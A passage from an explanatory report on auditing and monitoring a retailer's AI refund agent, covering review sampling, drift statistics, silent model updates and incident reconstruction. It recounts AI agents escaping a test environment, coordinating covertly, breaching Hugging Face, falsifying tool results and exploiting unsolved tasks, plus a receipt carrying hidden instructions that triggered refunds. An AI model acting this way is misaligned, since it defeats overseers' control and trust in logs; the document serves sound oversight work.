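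An R² of 0.7 is optimistic for rare failures. When 1.7% of refunds are bad, the judge with 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity has an R² of about 0.3. By Kim's formula, the retailer would still need about 140 human reviews, even if the judge scored all 10,000 refunds.

Reviewers can save more time by reading a larger share of the refunds on which the judge is unreliable. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, one with an R² of 0.8 and the other 0.3. Reviewing 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total, gives the same precision as 200 human reviews. With a poor split, reviewers would have to read 195 items for the same precision.

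In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) adjust the selection as results come in. Their program is more likely to send an item to a person if the judges' outputs and earlier reviews suggest that the human verdict is hard to predict. Every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the program can weight the results correctly. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. Its intervals remain valid even if staff check the results repeatedly and stop once the intervals are narrow enough.

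### When reviewers make mistakes

These methods all treat the human verdict as correct. If the March reviewers caught only 80% of the bad refunds they read, the estimate should be 130, not 104. Wrong rejections can distort the estimate even more when failures are rare. If reviewers wrongly reject one in 200 correct refunds, those errors account for about 49 of the 104.

A second reviewer can catch wrong rejections with little work, because only nine of the March refunds had a "bad" verdict. To find missed failures, the second reviewer should also read a random share of the refunds that the first reviewer passed, without seeing the first verdict.

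Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people independently read the same 80 conversations. The first flagged defects in 15 and the second in 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, but they would have agreed on 74% by chance because most had no defect. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.61. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one reader had missed. The second reader flagged only 8 of the first reader's 15 conversations, so even a careful person working alone can miss nearly half of the defects.

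Showing reviewers the judge's findings can help. Mohl and colleagues report that their scanners found some flaws that people could hardly have found without them. But the people who checked the final results could see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The retailer can avoid this by having reviewers record their own verdicts before they see the judge's.

Choi and colleagues point out that a single verdict per refund is not enough to establish the true failure rate if nobody knows how often reviewers are wrong. In that case, the retailer needs to have refunds reviewed more than once or have a panel settle disputed cases.

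### When the inspected party adapts

People may change their behaviour once they know how the retailer selects refunds for review. If customers learn that reviewers read every refund above $200, some will claim $190. An employee who can misuse the agent's credential could do the same.

*Audit Games* (Blocki et al., 2013) models an audit as a game between a defender, such as a hospital, and an adversary, such as an employee. The defender first commits to how it will divide its inspections and how severely it will punish violations. The adversary learns this strategy and chooses the best response. Severe punishment also harms the defender, so the defender can't simply threaten an enormous penalty and inspect almost nothing.

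A simplified version shows how little a small sample deters fraud. Let q be the chance of review, g what a customer gains from a false claim that nobody reviews, and L what the customer loses if a reviewer catches it. A false claim doesn't pay if:

q × L > (1 − q) × g

The retailer reviews 300 of its 9,800 small refunds, so q is about 3%. A sample this small can help to measure fraud but does little to prevent it. To deter a false claim of $180, L would have to exceed $5,700. If the worst penalty is a closed account that the customer values at $100, the retailer would have to review more than 64% of such claims to deter them. In practice both thresholds would be higher, because reviewers don't recognise every false claim they read.

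The retailer can review a larger share of refunds where a false claim pays most, but it should still choose them at random. That way, even a customer who knows that the retailer reviews 3% of small refunds can't tell whether it will review hers. For the same reason, the retailer should draw the sample after the refunds have gone out and keep the selection secret from anyone who could alter the records.

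Later work makes the model more realistic. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) covers inspectors who can each check only some kinds of violation, such as when only the finance team can see bank details. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) covers one auditor who faces many different parties. The best strategy in games of this type is hard to compute even with two such parties.

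Penalties of this kind don't deter the refund agent, but its behaviour can still adapt to the reviews. If engineers keep changing its instructions until reviewers stop finding faults, they may fix faults only in the kinds of refunds that reviewers read. Some of the reviews should therefore always cover refunds drawn at random from all refunds.

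## Detecting that an agent's behaviour has changed

If reviewers find errors in 2% of the agent's decisions one month and 3% the next, the agent may have changed, customers may have sent harder cases, or the difference may be chance. The retailer has to find out which before it tries to fix anything, because new instructions for the agent won't help if the cause is a rush of late returns after Christmas.

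### Five causes of drift

| Cause | Example | Who makes the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new model behind the same name | The name in the retailer's code stays the same, but a newer model answers | The model's provider |
| Altered instructions or tools | The order tool starts to return dates in another format | The retailer's engineers or a supplier |
| A different mix of cases | More customers ask for refunds after the deadline | Customers |
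| A changed policy | The return period falls from 60 days to 30 | The retailer's managers |
| Accumulated memory | The agent applies a note from one dispute to other customers | Nobody in particular |

The version fields in the log quickly show whether instructions or tools changed. A policy change is a special case because the agent's behaviour should change with it. If refusals don't rise after the retailer shortens the return period, the agent is probably still following the old rule.

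Memory is harder to check because it changes a little with each case. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes one kind of memory drift to repeated summarising, which loses detail each time. A note that the agent "waived the photograph once for a regular customer" could end up as "regular customers need no photograph". The paper does not measure how often this kind of drift occurs. In a simulation reported in *Agent Drift* (2026), drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure cannot be used to predict how soon a deployed agent will drift.

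### Silent model updates

Providers often offer a model under an alias, a name that they can point to newer versions, whereas a snapshot is a fixed version with its own name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the alias `deepseek-chat` pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek published notes on these releases, so a careful customer could have followed them. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and that the provider doesn't disclose. This includes changes to safety filters, hidden instructions or request routing, even if the model itself stays the same.

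Researchers scored nine providers and seven hosting companies on what outsiders can learn about such changes. All nine providers had versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers can pin, which lets them keep using that exact version. Two published which snapshot each alias currently points to. None let outsiders verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. This seems to be more a choice than a technical limit, since Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash of its content.

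One person did the scoring using public documents and standard access, and the other checked the evidence. The results show that providers could change a model without customers knowing, but not how often they do so.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives some idea of how often model services change. The researchers sent hourly requests to 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to possible first words of its answer, which can shift even when the answer looks the same. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay fixed. The changes are unconfirmed. The researchers asked two of the providers about them, and both declined to share details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

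Some services don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for inputs on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because a tiny change in the model can greatly change how often each one appears. Sending these inputs repeatedly detected changes about as well as methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only methods. The retailer can learn from such an alarm that something in the service changed, but not whether refunds got worse.

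### Telling a changed agent from changed cases

The retailer can separate the two with a fixed test set, for example 300 past requests with known right answers. It runs the agent on them every week with the live instructions, using a test version of the payment system so that no money moves. The requests never change, so a lasting change in the results must come from the agent or the systems around it.

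Two runs will still differ somewhat because the model's outputs vary. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends measuring this variation first, by repeating the same task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. The retailer then compares the weekly results with live traffic:

| Fixed test set | Live traffic | Likely explanation |
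| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Same | No change large enough to detect |
| Same | Changed | Different cases, or a cause that the test leaves out |
| Changed | Changed | The agent changed |
| Changed | Same | The agent changed on cases that are now rare, or two changes cancel out |

In the second row, the retailer can check the mix of cases directly. Suppose the agent refuses 90% of late requests and 3% of the others. If late requests grow from 8% to 20% of all requests, the overall refusal rate doubles from about 10% to 20%, even though the agent treats each kind of request as before. The retailer should therefore compare refusal rates separately for late and timely requests.

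The test can easily miss changes caused by the agent's memory. If each test starts with an empty memory, the results will stay the same however misleading the live agent's notes have become. The retailer can run the set twice, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the live one. *DriftGuard* (2026) applies this idea to single memories. It compares paired runs to measure how a memory affects the agent's next tool, its arguments and the structure of the steps, and then whether the memory leads to a security violation or a failed task.

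### The population stability index

To compare outcomes between two periods, many companies use the population stability index (PSI). With p as an outcome's share in the first period and q as its share in the second, the formula is:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Suppose the agent used to refund 70% of requests, escalate 20% to a person and refuse 10%. It now refunds 60%, escalates 20% and refuses 20%:

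| Outcome | p | q | (p − q) × ln(p/q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Escalate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.069 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.085 |

A value below 0.1 is usually treated as no important change, so this one would raise no alarm even though refusals have doubled. If the retailer receives about 14,300 requests a month, about 1,400 more customers are now refused each month.

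The index is even less sensitive to rare outcomes. If the share of refunds sent to the wrong card rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the index is only 0.02. The retailer should therefore set separate limits for the outcomes it cares about most.

The 0.1 threshold is also not adjusted for sample size. If nothing has changed, chance produces an average index of roughly (k − 1) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where k is the number of outcomes and n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes. With three outcomes and 50 requests in each period, that average is 0.08, close to the threshold. With 14,300 requests in each period, it is below 0.0003, so an index of 0.085 is far too large to attribute to chance.

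### Comparing two windows of reviewed actions

The index measures what the agent did, not whether it was right. For that, the retailer needs the verdicts from its reviewed samples. Suppose reviewers normally find errors in 2% of decisions, counting wrong refusals as well as bad refunds, and the retailer wants to notice a rise to 4%. The simplest way is to compare the error rates in two periods, or windows. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a test at the 5% level, each window needs:

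n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140 reviewed actions

If people review 500 randomly chosen actions a month, it takes more than two months to fill the second window.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses each review as soon as it arrives. It starts at zero. After each reviewed action, the program adds the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at a 4% error rate than at 2%:

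- for an error: ln(0.04/0.02) = +0.693
- for a correct action: ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.021

If the sum falls below zero, the program sets it back to zero. If it passes a threshold h, the program raises an alarm.

It takes about 34 correct actions to cancel one error. At the normal error rate of 2%, an average of 49 correct actions follow each error, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 4%, the average is only 24, and the sum climbs by about 0.2 per error. Resetting the sum to zero prevents months of good work from building up a large negative balance, which would delay the next alarm.

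The threshold sets the trade between delay and false alarms. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the same trade for monitoring language models in general. For the refund agent, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold h | Reviews between false alarms | Reviews to detect a rise to 4% | Delay at 500 reviews a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
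| 3 | about 3,300 | about 290 | 17 days |
| 4 | about 10,000 | about 410 | 25 days |
| 5 | about 28,000 | about 530 | 32 days |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 cuts the rate of false alarms by a factor of more than eight but less than doubles the delay. With a threshold of 4, the retailer can expect a false alarm about once every 20 months, which seems acceptable if it means noticing a doubled error rate in under a month.

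These figures depend on the assumed rates. A rise to only 3% takes about 1,000 reviews to detect, because the sum barely climbs. If the normal error rate is actually 2.5%, false alarms come about four times as often. The retailer should therefore estimate the normal rate carefully, from several months of reviews if it can.

Limits for other measures need the same care. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) reports a simulation of 17 agents in which a drift alarm with its limit set by a common method flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk class. The sample sizes used to set the limit caused the problem, and calibrating the alarm on exactly the comparison that the live monitor would make fixed it.

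### Why daily checks need a different test

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if staff run it once, on a sample whose size they chose in advance. Staff with a dashboard may be tempted to check it every day. If they test each day's results separately for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Testing the growing total each day raises the chance less because the results overlap, but it still reaches about 28% after 30 tests and keeps rising with more.

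*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) compares two methods for detecting harmful shifts, each designed to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10%. Both stayed within that limit when used for a single check. Under continuous monitoring, the conventional method quickly exceeded it, while the other method, which is based on betting, did not.

Tests of the second kind are anytime-valid: their false-alarm rate holds no matter when staff look at the results or stop the test. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses one to look for changes in a model's behaviour. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence against it.

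For the refund agent, the bettor's money could double after each error (0.04/0.02) and shrink by about 2% after each correct action (0.96/0.98). The alarm sounds when the money reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate that the retailer accepts. For α = 5%, that is $20. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the reason this works, which is a result called Ville's inequality:

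P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if nothing has changed

The logarithms of the two factors are 0.693 and −0.021, the same steps as in the cumulative sum. Unlike the cumulative sum, the bettor's money is never reset. This keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% however long the monitoring lasts, whereas a cumulative sum will eventually raise a false alarm. But the bettor also loses money while the agent works well. After 1,000 reviews at the normal error rate, the bettor typically has less than a cent left, and detecting a rise to 4% would then take about 1,200 more reviews.

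The retailer can shorten this delay by starting a new $1 bet each month, but it then has to raise the alarm level for each of the twelve bets from $20 to $240 to keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 5%. An anytime-valid test suits a single question, such as whether last week's new instructions made the agent worse. A cumulative sum is usually better for monitoring that goes on for years.

### How small a change a test can detect

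A test that finds no change is reassuring only if it could have detected one. If the agent handles 95% of the 300 fixed cases correctly, comparing two independent runs can reliably detect a drop of about 5 percentage points. The retailer would need about 830 cases to detect a drop of 3 points.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured such limits for two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would turn down more money, access or influence than its task needed. Another model classified the answers.

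Kaplan first compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Across 40 versions and settings, the average difference was 0.6 percentage points, though a typical single difference was about 3. The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time ranged from about 3 points to about 11, depending on the model and its settings. Most of the noise came from the tested models and little from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

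Kaplan then caused drift on purpose by training the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, with a varying share of subtly harmful ones. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and operators can switch this off. The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers fell, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
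| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers passed as unchanged with reasoning on, but was 30 points worse with reasoning off. A retailer that tests its agent with full reasoning and then shortens the reasoning to save money could miss such a change, so it should run the fixed set with the settings its customers get. Kaplan studied deliberate training in two small models, not updates by a provider, and the effects may differ in size in larger models.

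### Cases that testers missed or misread

A test can detect a real change and still mislead about its nature. In an early study, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts that the share of code answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Part of the drop came from a change in output format, though many people took it as proof that the model had become worse at programming. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran the whole answer, marks included. A program that ran the answers unedited would also have failed, so the retailer should score format and correctness separately.

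Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that the company's own checks failed to detect. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to those servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Two other faults began in late August and corrupted some outputs, for example by putting Thai characters into English answers.

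Users complained from early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from single mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms.

A weekly test by the retailer would probably have missed the first fault too. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, only two or three of 300 test requests would have been affected. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so a few customers could have had many bad answers while most had none. Average scores would not show this pattern, so the retailer should also look at results by customer and by conversation.

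In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the model and the service for outside developers were unaffected. The faults were in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and two related products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It restored the higher setting on 7 April, after complaints.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
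- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse.

Anthropic had tested the short-answer instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. It found a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation. The second fault had passed human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

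Both accounts are Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company could check the details. They are fairly believable on the main point, since a company has little reason to invent failures of its own tests. In both cases users noticed first, so the retailer should count complaints about the agent each week and treat a rise alone as an alarm.

### What to do after an alarm

The retailer should first rerun the fixed test set with the last configuration known to work. If the old results return, engineers can restore the new components one at a time until the results change again. This works only if the old model is still available, which is a good reason to pin a snapshot from the start.

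A pinned model can still be retired, and the date can differ between services. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September. The provider can also change its servers, filters and routing without changing the pinned name. The retailer should check that its contract allows regular tests, because six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or have competition clauses that might cover it.

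Restoring an agent's old instructions may not restore its old behaviour if it has a memory. In an experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), an agent's answers stayed far from the original ones after the researchers restored its instructions but kept 50 items of memory. The memories may have carried the change forward. A simpler explanation, which the paper also offers, is that any difference in the input can greatly change the wording of answers. To tell which explanation is right, the retailer would have to clear a copy of the memory and rerun the tests.

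If the cause remains unclear, the retailer can narrow the agent's scope, for example by lowering the limit from $200 to $50 or sending all late returns to staff. This is often better than switching the agent off, because the fixed test set may show that the agent has got worse at only one kind of request. Chishti and colleagues recommend setting minimum results for each kind of task in advance and blocking an update that falls short. They tested this on 25 programming prompts with several Claude models and found more changes in structured output than in database or login code. The trial was small, and they say they chose the minimum results by intuition.

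Sometimes the change is acceptable or even welcome, as when a new model refuses more requests because it recognises forged receipts. If the retailer accepts the change, it should record what changed, which results it looked at, who accepted it and why. It should also save the new results as a second baseline. Without such a record, staff may investigate the same change again, or assume that an unnoticed change was approved.

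### Stable but wrong

An agent can be consistently wrong without its behaviour changing. Suppose an agent has deducted $6 for postage from every refund since its launch, although the returns policy promises the full price. The mix of refunds and refusals stays the same, and the stability index is close to zero. If reviewers compare refunds only with earlier refunds, they won't count the deduction as an error. The agent will also pass the fixed test set if engineers saved its first answers as the correct ones. A person should therefore work out the expected answers from the policy, without looking at what the agent did.

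An agent's behaviour can also change while its score stays steady. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Similarly, the refund agent could start sending every customer the same stock explanation with no change in its error rate.

The retailer will miss slow changes if it compares each month only with the one before. An error rate of 2% that grows by a tenth each month never rises sharply, but it passes 6% within a year. The retailer should keep comparing against the original baseline, even after it has accepted a newer one.

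## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

Suppose the reconciliation on the morning of 7 June shows 40 refunds of $190 that nobody can explain, all to the same four cards within 50 minutes. The retailer stops the agent, and its managers ask what happened, what caused it and who is responsible.

These questions need different evidence. The payment processor's records establish most of what happened. To establish the cause, investigators have to judge whether the refunds would have gone out without the suspected cause. Responsibility depends on who had a duty to prevent the refunds, which traces don't record.

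Even a log that covers the whole chain of delegation records only who did what, so investigators also need contracts, job descriptions and records of decisions to find out whose job it was to check receipts.

### Building a timeline

1. Preserve the evidence. Before anyone restarts the agent again, staff copy its logs, memory, instructions and temporary files, and store a hash of each copy to show later that nobody has changed it. They also ask the payment processor and the model's provider to keep their records, which may otherwise expire.
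2. Align the clocks, using events that two systems both recorded. The deployment server, which installs new versions of the agent, recorded a restart at 01:56. The agent's log, whose times match the processor's, shows the same restart at 02:08. The server's clock was therefore 12 minutes slow.
3. Join the records by identifier. The tool call's identifier links 31 of the 40 refunds to a trace.
4. List the events in corrected time, with the source of each.
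5. Mark the gaps, so that nobody mistakes a missing record for a quiet period.
6. Write down every plausible explanation before testing any of them.
7. Test each explanation against records that the agent did not write.
8. State how confident each finding is, and what evidence would change it.

| Corrected time (UTC) | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 02:01 | A customer uploads a receipt | Support system |
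| 02:03 | First $190 refund | Processor and trace |
| 02:07 | New instructions go live (recorded as 01:55) | Deployment server |
| 02:20–02:31 | Nine refunds; the agent's log is empty | Processor only |
| 02:51 | Last $190 refund | Processor and trace |

The new instructions went live four minutes after the first refund, so they can't have started the refunds, although they may have made later ones more likely. The uncorrected times put the instructions eight minutes before the first refund, which makes them look like the obvious cause.

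Two other explanations remain. If a thief had used the retailer's credential from outside, the processor's log should show requests from an unfamiliar network address, but all 40 came from the retailer's own server. If the receipt contained hidden instructions to the model, the same file should appear in the conversations that led to the refunds. It appears in the support system's records of all 31 conversations that investigators can identify.

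The retailer can therefore report that the receipt very likely triggered 31 refunds and probably triggered the other nine, though an employee with server access could have made those nine during the gap.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they coordinated by leaving messages for each other in a shared storage system.

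Two reports appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

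The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted to the discussion site LessWrong criticised OpenAI for these terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

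#### Linking two sets of records

OpenAI and Hugging Face at first investigated separately. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its network. The alert showed no sign of a connection to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced three days earlier. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the break-in.

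OpenAI took this match only as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. This made the link much stronger, because a thief could have obtained the same credentials independently but would have had little reason to use the same server and storage account.

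#### Counting messages and agents

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. The copy had about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz", the agents' usual mark for a message. Counting each of these as a message would have greatly overstated the number of messages, because the agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of entries each.

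After grouping the pieces, the investigators had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They estimated that the entries they couldn't classify contained a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files, for a total of more than 70,000. A second method, based on what agents wrote and read in the transcripts, gave about 110,000. The investigators think this is too high, partly because it seems to include messages that agents tried to post but couldn't.

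The figure of about 1,200 agents matches the result of a simple text search. OpenAI searched its ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the message board's address followed by "zz" and found 1,196.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript to count the agents that took part in the attack. It marked passages in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped the attack, for example by looking for exposed credentials. About 700 agents had such passages in their transcripts. The count depends on the model's judgement, and some of these agents may have taken part only briefly.

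#### Checking for missing transcripts

These counts would be too low if many transcripts were missing. At first, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 selected transcripts, which turned out to contain only about 30% of the agents' activity on the board. The investigators did not discover that some agents had falsified the results of tool calls until they had the fuller set.

To test the fuller set, they drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely agent for six more, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity. A result of 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 94.5%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support that wording.

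#### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for the individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had received the real time from another system, for example in the reply from a website. They then spread the entries between two such moments evenly:

estimated time = t₁ + (k/n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the two known times, n is the number of entries from one to the other, and k is the action's position among them. If the known times are 10:00 and 10:10 with 50 entries between them, the 20th entry gets the time 10:04.

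To check the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The known times tend to lie close together, so the test gives little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any. They also compared 20 estimated times with exact ones from OpenAI, and the errors were at most a few minutes.

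This is precise enough to show that most agents joined the attack on 11 July, but not always to show which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool result before the agent whose method spread to others did. Wijk and colleagues mention inaccurate times as one possible reason for this order.

#### Records that the agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified tool results. In one case an agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they can't rule out less obvious ones.

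OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. This seems to conflict with the report by Wijk and colleagues, who had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing theirs. OpenAI may mean different logs, but neither report makes this clear.

A trace is not fully independent of the agent, even if separate software writes it, because the agent may be able to alter a result before the software records it. Signing or chaining the records would not reveal such a change.

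The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the storage system. The investigators found attempts to delete messages but none that succeeded, and consider it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way.

#### What caused the break-in

METR separates the facts of an incident from its root cause, such as the training that produced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation of both to take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training, so the only evidence about it comes from OpenAI.

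ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had solved 198 of them in OpenAI's tests. These 198 are 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This strongly suggests that tasks without a solution led agents to search for ways around the test.

OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded some agents for cheating, and that probing of the surrounding systems became more common during one training run. Both findings are consistent with training having produced the behaviour. But OpenAI looked for these patterns after the incident and in its own records, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

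At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but still don't know which.

The reports also don't settle who was responsible. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI staff to link unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. This decision belongs in the timeline alongside the agents' actions. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

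### Replaying the incident

Giving the agent the same input again to see whether it repeats a mistake provides only weak evidence about the cause, partly because the model's outputs vary. If the agent makes the mistake in one run out of 50, there is a 67% chance that it won't appear in any of 20 replays. If the mistake reappears, the replay shows that this input can lead to it, but something else may have caused the original error.

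Investigators may also be unable to run the model involved. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had carried out most of the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not run it. A retailer has the same problem if its supplier has replaced the model.

Outside systems have also changed. If the agent looks up the order again in July, it will find that the retailer has already refunded it. Engineers can feed the recorded tool results back to the model instead, but this works only as long as the model makes the same calls as before. If it looks up a different order, they have no recorded result to return.

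Replay is more useful for ordinary code, which usually gives the same result each time. If the application again turns a recorded $18 into $180, engineers have found the fault.

Engineers can also test a suspected cause by replaying the conversation many times. They might run the receipt conversation 100 times with the hidden text and 100 times without it, in a test version of the payment system. If the agent makes the bad refund 12 times with the text and never without it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the experiment shows that the text can trigger such refunds. Investigators still need the support system's records to establish that the text was present on 7 June.

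After the incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. These experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary, suggest that the missing safeguards mattered but don't show which one would have prevented the break-in.

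A company can also run a new detector on old transcripts, which stay the same from one test to the next. OpenAI reports that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that monitor after learning what had happened in this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of whether it would catch the next one.

### Finding the step that went wrong

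An investigator may want a language model to find the faulty step in a trace with hundreds of steps. Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have led to success. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2%.

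*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could find and classify the 841 errors that people had marked in 148 long traces. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The task itself is also hard, because people have to guess what would have happened if a step had been different.

The Hugging Face investigation provides more recent evidence, but no score comparable with these. GPT-5.6 Sol did well at finding the author of a known message but was less reliable when Wijk and colleagues asked it to recognise and interpret behaviour. It missed some falsified tool results, left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and described nonexistent differences between two datasets. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once failed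 to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They used it anyway because nobody could have read so much text in six days. The retailer's traces are far shorter. A model can suggest which steps to look at, and a person can check those steps against the processor's records.

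### When the log is missing

Sometimes the log is gone and only the agents' text survives. Investigators may still be able to tell which agent wrote what if the software embedded a signal for each agent during generation. The signal slightly changes how often the model chooses certain words, in a pattern that readers don't notice but investigators with the right key can detect.

In experiments without conventional logs, Nian and colleagues used planted signals to identify which agent generated which tokens, or short pieces of text, and report scores of 0.82 to 0.87. This could help the retailer find out which of several agents promised the refund in a message they all contributed to, but only if it planted the signals before the incident.

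The method identifies who wrote a text, but it can't establish whether an action complied with the rules. If the surviving message promises a customer $240, the signal may show that the refund agent wrote it, but not whether a supervisor had approved the refund or whether the processor paid it.

### Reasoning text as evidence

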